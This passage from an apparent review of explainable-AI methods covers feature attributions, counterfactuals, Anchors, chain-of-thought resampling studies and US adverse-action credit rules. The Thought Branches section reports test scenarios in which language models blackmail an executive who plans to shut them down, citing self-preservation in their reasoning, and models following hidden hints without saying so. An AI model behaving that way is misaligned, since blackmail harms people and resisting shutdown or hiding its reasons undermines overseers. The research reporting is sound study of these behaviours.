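The control group already named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, probably because much of the advice was common sense. The groups were also small. With 15 people in each, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about one standard deviation or larger, so it may have missed a modest benefit from the examples.

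Two examples would teach less than a rule because they only narrow a limit to a range. If the advice changed between a day with 10 minutes of exercise and a day with 25, the limit could be anywhere in between, while the rule gives it as 17. With 18 situations and six limits, participants saw about three pairs of examples per limit. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that a longer learning phase might have improved the results for the examples.

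The reason the rules did not improve predictions is less clear. Most participants who had seen either kind of explanation said it was difficult to apply to new situations, and several wanted to know the reason behind a rule. Each rule also covered only one factor, so someone who learned the limit for alcohol did not learn what the system would advise for a person who had also slept badly.

The group with rules nevertheless rated their own understanding higher than the control group did. Across all participants, these ratings had practically no correlation with how well people predicted the advice (r = −0.007).

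In the second experiment, 45 other people used the faulty system, which was right two-thirds of the time. They first received feedback on 18 decisions, so they could learn when not to trust it. They then chose a dose in 30 situations after seeing the system's advice and explanation. People with either kind of explanation followed the advice more often than the control group, but did not make significantly more correct decisions. The explanations did little to protect them when the system was wrong, as with the clinicians who saw heatmaps from a biased model.

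The evidence for this effect is stronger for examples (p < 0.001) than for rules (p = 0.049). The result for rules excludes one participant who followed the advice only a third of the time, and this exclusion changed the outcome of the analysis.

Van der Waa and colleagues wrote all the explanations by hand and assumed that a program could pick out the most relevant factor. A real program might produce less helpful rules and examples.

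### Generalising from Shapley values

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether people overestimate what they learn from Shapley values. Psychologists had already found that people think they understand things like bicycles quite well until they have to explain how those things work, a bias called the illusion of explanatory depth.

The participants played private lenders on a website. They saw 16 loan requests at a time in a spreadsheet, along with each borrower's risk of default, which a random forest predicted from seven features. The colour of a cell showed its Shapley value, with red for features that raised the predicted risk and blue for those that lowered it. Participants could load another 16 requests or enter an invented one. Afterwards they wrote down how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions and saw their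 results.

After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew the effect of each value and how the features interacted.

| Stage | 40 supervised participants | 107 crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Shapley values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
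| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The crowd workers felt they understood the model better after seeing the Shapley values, but ended up less confident than before seeing any explanation. On average, they answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the supervised participants answered 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The study does not show how much the Shapley values contributed to these scores, because nobody took the test after seeing only the predictions. The crowd workers also spent less than four minutes on average exploring the explanations.

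Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, cites this study as evidence that people generalise from a collection of Shapley explanations, usually incorrectly. The two-rule credit model shows how this can happen. Nora and Paul both have an income of 30. Compared with the bank's approved applicants, 60% of whom have an income of 50 and savings of 5, and 40% an income of 30 and savings of 25, Nora's income has a Shapley value of −0.6 and Paul's −0.3. In a spreadsheet like the study's, both values would count against the applicant. A reader could easily conclude that Paul should earn more, although the model approves him at any income because his savings are 25.

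### Hundreds of counterfactuals

Perhaps people need more examples, or more control over which ones they see. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 64 students in Karlsruhe. The students studied a random forest that sorted cases into two classes using five features. The features were labelled only A to E, so the students could not rely on common sense, as people could with the insulin advice. Only A, B and C affected the class in the data.

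For 30 minutes, participants chose from ten prepared cases and clicked a button to get ten counterfactuals at a time from a modified version of DiCE. One group used fixed settings. For another, the program randomly changed the settings, making some features more likely to change and leaving others out. A third group controlled these settings with sliders.

| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User-controlled settings |
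|---|---|---|---|
| Cases selected plus sets of counterfactuals requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Test score out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

The students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings and were more frustrated, but they did not understand the model better. The test of understanding covered which features mattered, how the model would classify new cases and which change would reverse a classification.

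Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple for the sliders to help. Scores were fairly high in every group. Even students with fixed settings requested around 30 sets, or 300 counterfactuals, far more than the one or two that might come with a loan refusal. The study had no group without counterfactuals, so it compares ways of controlling them but does not measure their overall benefit.

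### Why a counterfactual may need a rule

Buijsman argues that a counterfactual explains a decision only if it suggests a more general rule. He builds on the philosopher James Woodward's account of scientific explanation. According to Woodward, to explain why a variable Y has its value, we need the actual value of another variable X and a generalisation about how Y changes with X. The generalisation must be at least approximately true, give the right value of Y for the actual X, and correctly predict a different value of Y for at least one other X.

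Buijsman applies this to an algorithm b with input X₁. A generalisation G explains the output if:

G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± ε

G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± ε for at least one input X₂ where b(X₂) ≠ b(X₁)

Here ε is the error we are willing to accept. The causes in this account are causes of the algorithm's output. Whether income affects repayment in the real world is a separate question.

Buijsman's main example is a window broken by a baseball. Someone might explain that the window would have survived if the ball had been travelling at a certain lower speed. A better explanation is that glass breaks when objects hit it above that speed, and the ball was travelling faster. Buijsman thinks the counterfactual works only because it makes us think of this rule.

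To support this, he offers another counterfactual, that the window would not have broken if the Earth had been more massive by a certain amount. This could be true, because stronger gravity would have pulled the ball to the ground before it reached the window. But people who do not think of gravity will learn almost nothing from this counterfactual about why the window broke.

Counterfactuals for algorithms can be just as puzzling even when they are less remote. Buijsman describes an image classifier that labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but classified the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. We can guess that the classifier associates yellow with bananas, but we cannot tell from the counterfactual alone when it will make this mistake again.

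A heatmap could highlight the shovel without showing whether its colour or shape mattered. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) accepts that heatmaps and counterfactuals correctly describe part of an algorithm's behaviour, but says they do not make the algorithm transparent.

Nora's case is a good test of Buijsman's claim about counterfactuals. She learns that the bank would have approved her with an income of 40 and everything else the same. This covers only one alternative, (40, 5). A year later she might have an income of 42 and savings of 6. To conclude that the bank will now approve her, she has to assume that more money never counts against an applicant. That is true of this model, but the explanation doesn't include it. Almost any practical use of a counterfactual involves a similar assumption, which supports Buijsman's view.

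But some conclusions do not need a broader rule about how the model treats other applicants. If two applications differ only in the applicant's race and get different decisions, the decision depended on race.

Woodward's definition allows for this, since a generalisation only has to cover one changed case. But then Nora's counterfactual also seems to qualify, because it gives her a very narrow generalisation: with savings of 5, the model refuses an income of 30 and approves an income of 40. So Buijsman's claim is more convincing as a claim about how good an explanation is. A single counterfactual is a very shallow explanation, and people have to guess how the model treats other cases.

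He considers an explanation deeper when its generalisation is broader, more accurate or uses more abstract variables. A rule about the energy of an impact, for instance, is more abstract than one about the speed of a baseball, and also covers stones. Suppose that out of every 100 applicants to Nora's bank, 50 fall below both limits, 30 are like (50, 5) and 20 are like (30, 25). We can then compare three generalisations:

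| Generalisation | Applicants covered | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| If savings are below 20, the bank approves only incomes of at least 40 | 80 | 80 |
| The bank approves only incomes of at least 40 | 100 | 80 |
| The bank approves incomes of at least 40 or savings of at least 20 | 100 | 100 |

The last one is the deepest. The other two are harder to rank because the first is more accurate but the second is broader. The second could also mislead Paul, one of the 20 people it gets wrong.

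Buijsman cites the insulin experiment in support of his account, but the results only partly support it. He describes both examples in each pair as counterfactual, but one of them had the same advice as the current situation. The examples did not improve predictions, as he would expect, but neither did the rules. He relates this to how narrow the rules were, since each applied to a single decision. He also cites earlier experiments by Lim and colleagues, in which people predicted a system's behaviour most accurately after seeing its decision rules.

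### When a simplification deceives

A general rule for a complex model usually has to simplify it. Cynthia Rudin, a critic of black-box models, argues that explanations of them must therefore be wrong. The philosopher Will Fleisher defends simplified explanations by comparing them with scientific models that leave out or distort details. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts the comparison but wants to test whether a particular simplification is justified.

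The ideal gas law, for example, treats the particles of a gas as if they did not interact. Real particles do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Leaving them out helps us see what does matter. According to Fleisher, LIME similarly uses a linear model that distorts the original model to bring out the features that made the difference, such as an applicant's high debt. This view is compatible with Buijsman's definition, which also allows a generalisation to be approximate.

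Some simplifications, however, are harmful because they distort something that affects the answer. Sullivan describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution in which deposits from roads could spread only five kilometres, while deposits from farms could spread much further. The five-kilometre limit saved computation but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed it.

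Sullivan's test begins with the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to understand a credit model can ignore that people with higher incomes tend to save more, if the model ignores it too, but someone who wants advice on getting a loan may need to consider it. The developers must then justify the kind of simplification they use and check that it leaves out only what makes no difference. Finally, they must make sure users understand the explanation's purpose and limits.

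She suggests three ways to check what the simplification leaves out:

- The simplified model gives the same output as the original for every input.
- Removing any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the decision unchanged.
- One of these conditions holds with at least a chosen probability.

LIME and SHAP fail the strictest version of this test. In one comparison Sullivan cites, the best explanation method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. She knows of no experiment that directly tests the removal of irrelevant features. But other researchers have manipulated both methods so that they hid the most important feature, so she doubts that LIME and SHAP would reliably pass such a test.

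Suppose Nora's bank explains her refusal by her income alone. The rule "approve only applicants with incomes of at least 40" agrees with the model for 80% of applicants. Sullivan thinks even 80% may be too low if the explanation is supposed to identify causes. Savings seem irrelevant if we replace Nora's with 13, which leaves the refusal unchanged, but not if we replace them with 25, which reverses it. Testing whether savings are irrelevant therefore requires choosing replacement values, as do the explanations the test is supposed to check.

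Even a justified simplification can mislead people who do not know where it fails. Physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure and use other equations there, but Nora does not know where a simplified explanation of the bank's model fails.

### Rules with a stated scope

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, gives users some of this information. For each case, it looks for an if-then rule that nearly guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features have. It reports two numbers with the rule:

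precision = share of alternatives satisfying the rule that get the same output as the case

coverage = share of all alternatives that satisfy the rule

The program starts with no conditions and adds them one at a time, keeping the most promising candidate rules. For each candidate, it draws alternatives that satisfy the rule and runs the model on them to estimate the rule's precision. It looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach a chosen precision, such as 95%.

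These are the candidates for Nora's refusal, using the same 100 applicants as before:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 50% | 100% |
| Income below 40 | 71% | 70% |
| Savings below 20 | 62.5% | 80% |
| Income below 40 and savings below 20 | 100% | 50% |

Only the last rule reaches 95%, so the bank would tell Nora that it refuses applicants with an income below 40 and savings below 20. Readers can see that this rule does not apply to Paul, whose savings are 25. They could not tell this from an explanation that only listed income as important.

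Ribeiro and colleagues found that people who saw anchors predicted a model's outputs for new cases more precisely and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations or none. The rules in the insulin experiment did not have this benefit, perhaps because each gave the limit for a single factor without showing which other situations the rule covered.

The precision is an estimate with sampling error. If the program drew only five applicants with incomes below 40, all five would be refusals about 19% of the time, and the rule "income below 40" would have an estimated precision of 100%. With 20 draws, this would happen about 0.1% of the time. Anchors therefore keeps drawing until the estimate is reliable enough.

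More draws do not help with choosing which population to draw from. Suppose only 2% of applicants at another branch with incomes below 40 have savings of 20 or more. The rule "income below 40" then has a precision of 98%, so the program can stop there without adding savings. A careful reader will notice that the rule has exceptions, but cannot tell that Paul is one of them.

The bank's software may also find a narrower rule than the one in the table. Programs often divide numerical features into ranges before searching for anchors. If Nora's income falls in a range from 25 to 35, a rule using that range can be perfectly precise without revealing the limit of 40.

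Nora also cannot learn from her anchor how to get the loan, because it covers only refusals. For the same reason, the anchor alone would not meet Buijsman's definition, which requires at least one case with a different output. The two counterfactuals, an income of 40 or savings of 20, provide such cases. If Nora also knows that more money never counts against an applicant, she can use the anchor and the counterfactuals together to predict the bank's decision as long as neither her income nor her savings fall. She could not predict, for example, whether an income of 45 would be enough if her savings fell to 2.

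## Resampling text and reasoning in language models

Explaining a language model by altering its input is harder than explaining a credit model, for two reasons. First, deleting a word can create text unlike any in the model's training data. Deleting "film" from "The film was not good" leaves "The was not good", and the model's output may reflect the broken sentence more than the missing word. Second, a language model usually picks each next word at random from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The model therefore has to be run many times on every alternative to estimate how often each answer occurs.

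### Deleted words and unfamiliar inputs

Many heatmaps for text are made by removing words and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that these heatmaps partly reflect chance factors in training. In their example, a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. A word is then removed by replacing it with a mask symbol, which the model never saw while learning this task, so the model's output for the symbol depends largely on factors such as its random starting weights.

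Suppose two copies of this model, trained with different random seeds, both give "superb" a 95% probability of being positive. The first gives the mask symbol 50% and the second gives it 80%. The word's attribution is then 0.45 in the first copy and 0.15 in the second, although both score the word itself the same.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words:

- hiding the word from the model's attention, the mechanism that lets it draw on other words in the text
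- replacing the word with the mask symbol
- deleting the word and closing the gap
- replacing the word's internal representation with zeros
- averaging the output over plausible words suggested by another model

In one study, researchers trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. Hiding the words from attention or replacing them with the mask symbol reduced accuracy the least. Averaging over plausible replacement words regularly gave accuracy more than 10 percentage points lower than the best method. This is surprising, because plausible words produce normal sentences. But they can also change the meaning, as when "very" replaces "not" in "The film was not good", so a drop in accuracy does not have to mean that the input was unfamiliar to the model.

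Their remedy is to show the model incomplete texts during training. Each example appears twice, once complete and once with 50% to 95% of its words missing. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but it raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the removal methods. However, someone who only uses a company's model cannot retrain it.

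Hase and colleagues also searched directly for the most important words. Their parallel local search starts from ten random selections of words, tries small changes to each and keeps the changes that improve a score. The table shows one such score, the average percentage-point drop in confidence after removing 5% to 50% of the words. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times per explanation.

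| Dataset | Training | LIME | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | Standard | 82.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| SNLI | With incomplete texts | 75.3 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | Standard | 52.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
| BoolQ | With incomplete texts | 36.3 | 31.6 | 47.8 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | Standard | 39.8 | 35.3 | 40.0 |
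| MultiRC | With incomplete texts | 28.6 | 22.2 | 27.0 |

The comparison favours the two searches, because they optimise the score used to rank the methods, while LIME does not. The scores were also lower for models trained on incomplete texts. Hase and colleagues explain that strange inputs can easily push a standard model's confidence to an extreme, which makes the removed words look more important than they are.

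*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) attributes outputs to whole sentences because attributions to single tokens (words or parts of words) are noisy. It looks for associations between prompt and output and does not claim to show causes. Because a model's answers vary randomly, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) runs each prompt 500 times and explains the most frequent response. That explanation may not apply to the model's other possible responses. The study covers seven prompts and eight models, including the old GPT-2.

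### Replacing a sentence of reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each sentence becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so a program can measure its influence by replacing it and letting the model carry on. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, do this in four steps:

1. They cut the text just before the sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each time, the model writes a new sentence in place of the original.
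2. They put the original sentence back and generate 100 continuations from there.
3. They drop the continuations from step 1 in which the new sentence means much the same as the original.
4. They compare how often each final answer occurs with and without the sentence.

The model writes the replacements itself, so they fit the preceding text better than a gap would. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers:

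importance = Σ p(a) · ln[p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the correct one occurs in 50% of continuations without the sentence and 60% with it. The importance is then 0.02. It is also 0.02 if the sentence lowers the rate to 40%, so you cannot tell from it whether the sentence helped. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the difference in rates, which is +10 percentage points in the first case and −10 in the second.

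Bogdan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on ten maths problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. They analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences each. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than those that recalled facts or did calculations.

In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until sentence 13 of its reasoning, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. After that, it was much more likely to reach the correct answer, 19. An older test, in which the model is interrupted and made to answer immediately, missed this turning point, probably because the model had not yet done the calculation.

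To check the results, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to each sentence and measured how this affected later ones. This measure correlated positively with the resampling measure in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of the disagreement is expected, because resampling also picks up indirect effects and contains sampling noise. The kinds of sentences that mattered most were similar in a smaller model.

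*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises resampling for being less local and requiring a lot of computation, and instead masks or removes parts of the reasoning. This requires less computation, but the resulting text can again be unlike the text the model was trained on.

### How many continuations are enough

Suppose removing a sentence lowers the rate of an answer from 60% to 50%. The standard error of the difference is:

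√(0.6 × 0.4 / n₁ + 0.5 × 0.5 / n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of continuations with and without the sentence.

| Continuations with the sentence | Continuations without it | Standard error | 95% interval for the 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 17 points | −22 to 42 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 points | −9 to 29 |
| 100 | 100 | 7 points | −4 to 24 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 points | 6 to 14 |

With 100 continuations on each side, the interval includes zero, so the sentence may have no effect. The top row applies when 90 of the 100 replacement sentences are excluded because they mean the same as the original. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates become unreliable when so few replacements are left.

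Testing many sentences also produces false alarms. If none of the 144 sentences in a solution had any effect, separate tests at the 5% level would flag about seven. Du and colleagues avoid most of these false alarms by assuming that the rate stays constant over stretches of reasoning and jumps at only a few steps. Their program looks for the jumps and pools the continuations within each stretch. With ten steps on either side of a jump and 50 continuations per step, the standard error in the example falls from 10 points to 3. They count a step as consequential only if it is at least 95% probable that it changed the rate by more than 10 points.

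In solutions to maths problems by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, only about 2% of steps were consequential, and they were hard to identify by reading the text. In one solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. Its chance of reaching its final answer did not change the first time, but rose from about 52% to 94% the second time, when it found a wrong sign in a coordinate.

Du and colleagues also trained other language models to identify the consequential steps from the text. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these models scored at most 0.10 for correct solutions, while estimates from half the continuations scored 0.51 to 0.64. Resampling finds these steps far better than reading the text, but its results with 50 continuations per step are still only moderately repeatable. The trained models did better on incorrect solutions, perhaps because an incorrect answer often appears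 suddenly in the last step, which is easy to spot.

A step without a measurable effect may still be necessary. If the model would do the same calculation in every continuation, the original sentence does not change how often the model reaches a given answer, even though the answer depends on that calculation.

Sampling 100 continuations for each of 144 sentences produces 14,400 continuations. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues analysed averaged about 4,200 tokens, and each continuation generates about half a solution on average, so explaining one solution takes roughly 30 million tokens. A standard error of 2 points for every sentence would take ten times as many tokens.

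### One chain of thought among many

Even a precise result for one chain of thought may not apply to the next, because the model may reason differently each time. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of thought is therefore too little evidence about why a model makes a decision.

In one scenario, a model handles a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. In some responses, the model threatens to expose him, and some of the reasoning before these threats includes statements that the model's survival comes first. Someone who read one such response would probably conclude that the model blackmailed him to preserve itself.

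Macar and colleagues took 20 responses with blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. The models often repeated an idea after it was removed, so the program removed it again each time, and they measured the effect only in continuations where the idea never returned. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four removals. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, whereas a drop in the blackmail rate from 60% to 50% would score 0.02. Plans for the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues do not rule out self-preservation as a cause, because a model's internal processing may not match what it writes.

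The choice of replacement text also mattered. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hesitate. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains of thought hardly changed the rate of blackmail. When the model generated sentences with the same kinds of meaning at that point, the effects were much larger, and some sentences eliminated blackmail entirely. This difference comes from the choice of reference text, not sampling error, but the sentences also differed in wording, so a better fit with the preceding text may not explain all of it.

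Another experiment tested influences that the reasoning never mentions. The model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. Macar and colleagues chose 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the questions without the hint, adding longer and longer parts of that reasoning. The rate of the wrong answer usually rose gradually. A test of one sentence at a time could easily miss this, since a shift of one or two points per sentence is well below the 7-point standard error from 100 continuations.

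Sampling one continuation per sentence across many chains of thought can be more informative than sampling many continuations from a single chain. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, using eight prompts for which its answers varied. They generated 500 chains of thought for each combination of résumé and name, sampled one continuation from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. Statements that the candidate was overqualified were among those that most reduced the chance of an interview. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a decision not to interview 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had settled the decision.

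The names suggested race (Black or white) and gender, but the reasoning never gave either as a reason. Some kinds of statement were still more common for Black women than for white men, and this difference correlated weakly (0.25) with the statements' effects on the decision. Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the amount of computation it requires, and they studied only a few specific prompts.

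### Editing the prompt

Users often want to know which part of a prompt caused a response. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, in which an AI agent tests possible causes by editing the prompt and running the model 30 times on each version.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 responses. The difference is 83 points with a standard error of about 7, so 30 runs are enough to detect an effect this large. The renamed script is also an ordinary input, unlike a text with missing words.

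The agent also tried other names. "Upper" and "lower" triggered the error too, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. The explanation that names suggesting a range mislead the model therefore fits more than one edit, although the agent tested only this script.

An investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments costs about $1 to $2 when Claude Opus runs it, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured effects more than the agent's written explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. For their main tests, they filtered out unstable behaviour, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna after trivial edits, so their results may make language models look easier to explain than they usually are.

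### Asking the model for a counterfactual

Asking the model what would have changed its answer takes much less compute than running experiments. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the changes that models propose really would change their answers, and whether they are the smallest changes that would. Seven models predicted incomes, house prices or heart disease from two to four features. The researchers ran each model on every combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per dataset, so they knew the nearest counterfactual in every case.

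| Average over seven models | Asked for any change | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| The change reversed the prediction (income data) | 97% | 36% |
| The change was the smallest possible (all three datasets) | 3% | 15% |

If one of these models had refused Nora's loan, it might have told her that an income of 200 and savings of 100 would have been enough, which is true but useless. Asked for the smallest change, it might have said an income of 32, a smaller change that would not have been enough. When OpenAI's o3 had to describe a counterfactual house worth over $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases.

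Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, and 91.4% of its false counterfactuals stayed false under every wording, so random variation in the predictions does not explain these failures. o3 identified the nearest of four cases in all 1,000 trials, so difficulty with the distance calculation does not explain its failures either. In 30 chains of thought from another model, they found no attempt by the model to predict its own behaviour. Telling it to do so raised the share of true counterfactuals only from 21% to 23%.

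Newer models have replaced the ones in this study. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) addresses similar questions about ordinary text, but its ten models come from the older LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on CHIVE's results to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their own response. The models improved substantially, including on new kinds of prompts, but did not clearly outperform Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the same conversation. The researchers also trained two small models on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did, so there was no sign that a model has special knowledge of itself. Anyone who can run a model can check its stated counterfactual by entering the changed input in a new conversation, several times if the answers vary.

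## Legal reasons for refused credit in the United States and the European Union

If Nora lived in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would require her bank to tell her the principal reasons it refused the loan. In the European Union, she could ask for information about how an automated system reached the decision. Neither law prescribes a single alternative to compare her with, so lenders can largely choose the comparison themselves.

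### Principal reasons in US law

The detailed rules are in Regulation B. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, the lender can send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant that she has a right to them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). The reasons must be specific, so the lender cannot just say that she missed the minimum score or did not meet its internal standards.

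The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes an official commentary on these rules. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires no particular number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that uses a scoring system must name factors that the system actually scored. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must list it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against her. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that she has not lived at her address long enough.

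The reasons must also come from the part of the process that led to the refusal. Some lenders automatically refuse anyone who has declared bankruptcy, and they must give the bankruptcy as the reason, regardless of how a model would have scored the application. If a score is neither high enough for approval nor low enough for refusal, and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must cover both the score and the employee's assessment. So even an attribution that describes the model perfectly can be the wrong explanation of the refusal.

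A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that used a credit score to list the key factors that lowered it. Lenders must still give the reasons for the refusal, since they may have refused the loan for something outside the credit score.

Regulation B also contains sample forms that list reasons such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A creditor that uses the main form properly satisfies the duty to state reasons, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile.

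### Two reference groups for one scorecard

The commentary describes two ways to select the reasons from a scoring system. Both use the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below an average. The first method takes the average over applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second takes it over all applicants.

Suppose a lender awards points for income and credit history and approves anyone with a total of at least 42. One applicant gets 10 points for income and 20 for credit history, so the lender refuses her.

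| Reference group | Average for income | Average for history | Her shortfall on income | Her shortfall on history | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants near the pass mark | 18 | 25 | 8 | 5 | Income |
| All applicants | 14 | 27 | 4 | 7 | Credit history |

The lender can calculate both averages from its complete records, so neither has sampling error. The leading reason changes only because the choice of reference changes. Under the commentary, the lender may use either method, or any other method that produces results substantially similar to one of them.

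With only two factors, the lender would probably list both, and the choice of reference group would change only their order. On a scorecard with 15 factors, that choice could determine which four the applicant sees. The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, but whether a factor is a principal reason can depend on the reference group.

In a scorecard that adds up points, each shortfall equals the size of the factor's Shapley value when the reference group is the background sample. For income and the first group, the value is 10 − 18, or −8. The official methods therefore amount to running SHAP with two different backgrounds. They can't be applied directly to a model like the one that refused Nora, because it has no separate score for each factor. A lender with such a model has to use something like SHAP to calculate each factor's contribution, but Hwang and colleagues found on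 credit data that SHAP's top-ranked feature can change from one run to the next.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that neither official method uses the decision boundary as its point of comparison. The applicant could therefore follow the leading reason as advice and still be refused. Raising her income score to 18 would bring her total to only 38, and raising her credit history score to 27 would bring it to only 37. A counterfactual explanation would have to find changes that add 12 points to her total.

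Barocas and colleagues also doubt that lenders necessarily follow the two methods. The law requires neither method, and lenders rarely disclose what they do instead.

### The withdrawn circulars

In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models, and compliance guides still cite them. The first, Circular 2022-03, bars lenders from using complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons (quoted in RiskTemplate's *AI Explainability*, 2026). It also reminded lenders to check the accuracy of explanation methods that only approximate a model, but did not specify how, according to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023).

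Circular 2023-03 concerned the sample forms. The software vendor Multimodal summarises it as a warning against generic reasons. For example, a lender should not write "purchasing history" if the model relied on particular behaviour that the applicant would not guess from those words.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that both circulars were among the 67 documents the agency withdrew on May 12, 2025. The law firm Krieg DeVault reports that the agency justified the withdrawals partly by saying that it was reducing its enforcement work and that non-binding guidance creates no rights for people to rely on.

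America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the CFPB as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final". In the meantime, the agency is not supposed to enforce or rely on the documents. Consumers' lawyers may still rely on them, and NCLC (2025), which offers such lawyers guidance, considers many of them useful in court.

The withdrawal did not change the Act, Regulation B or the official commentary. A lender that uses a neural network must still disclose the actual reasons for a refusal, and the commentary makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. The withdrawal did remove the agency's statement of how the general rule applies to such models and its warning that an explanation tool may be inaccurate. The evidence on these tools suggests that the warning was justified.

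### Tests of explanation tools on credit models

Blattner and Spiess, both professors at Stanford, tested such tools with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre. The project's funders included the bank JPMorgan Chase. Six technology companies took part in the tests on refusals, and the researchers also tested four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

The models were built from credit records of consumers across the United States between 2009 and 2017. Two were relatively simple, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The other two were an XGBoost model and a neural network with hundreds of features. The researchers drew 3,000 credit card applicants whose probability of default the XGBoost model put above 10%, and treated them as refused. For each applicant, a tool had to name the four features that contributed most to the refusal.

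Nobody knows the correct four features for a real applicant, so Blattner and Spiess used two indirect tests. First, they checked whether the model would also refuse other applicants with similar values for the four features. Second, they improved the four features and compared the resulting fall in the predicted probability of default with the effect of improving randomly chosen features, or features closely correlated with the four.

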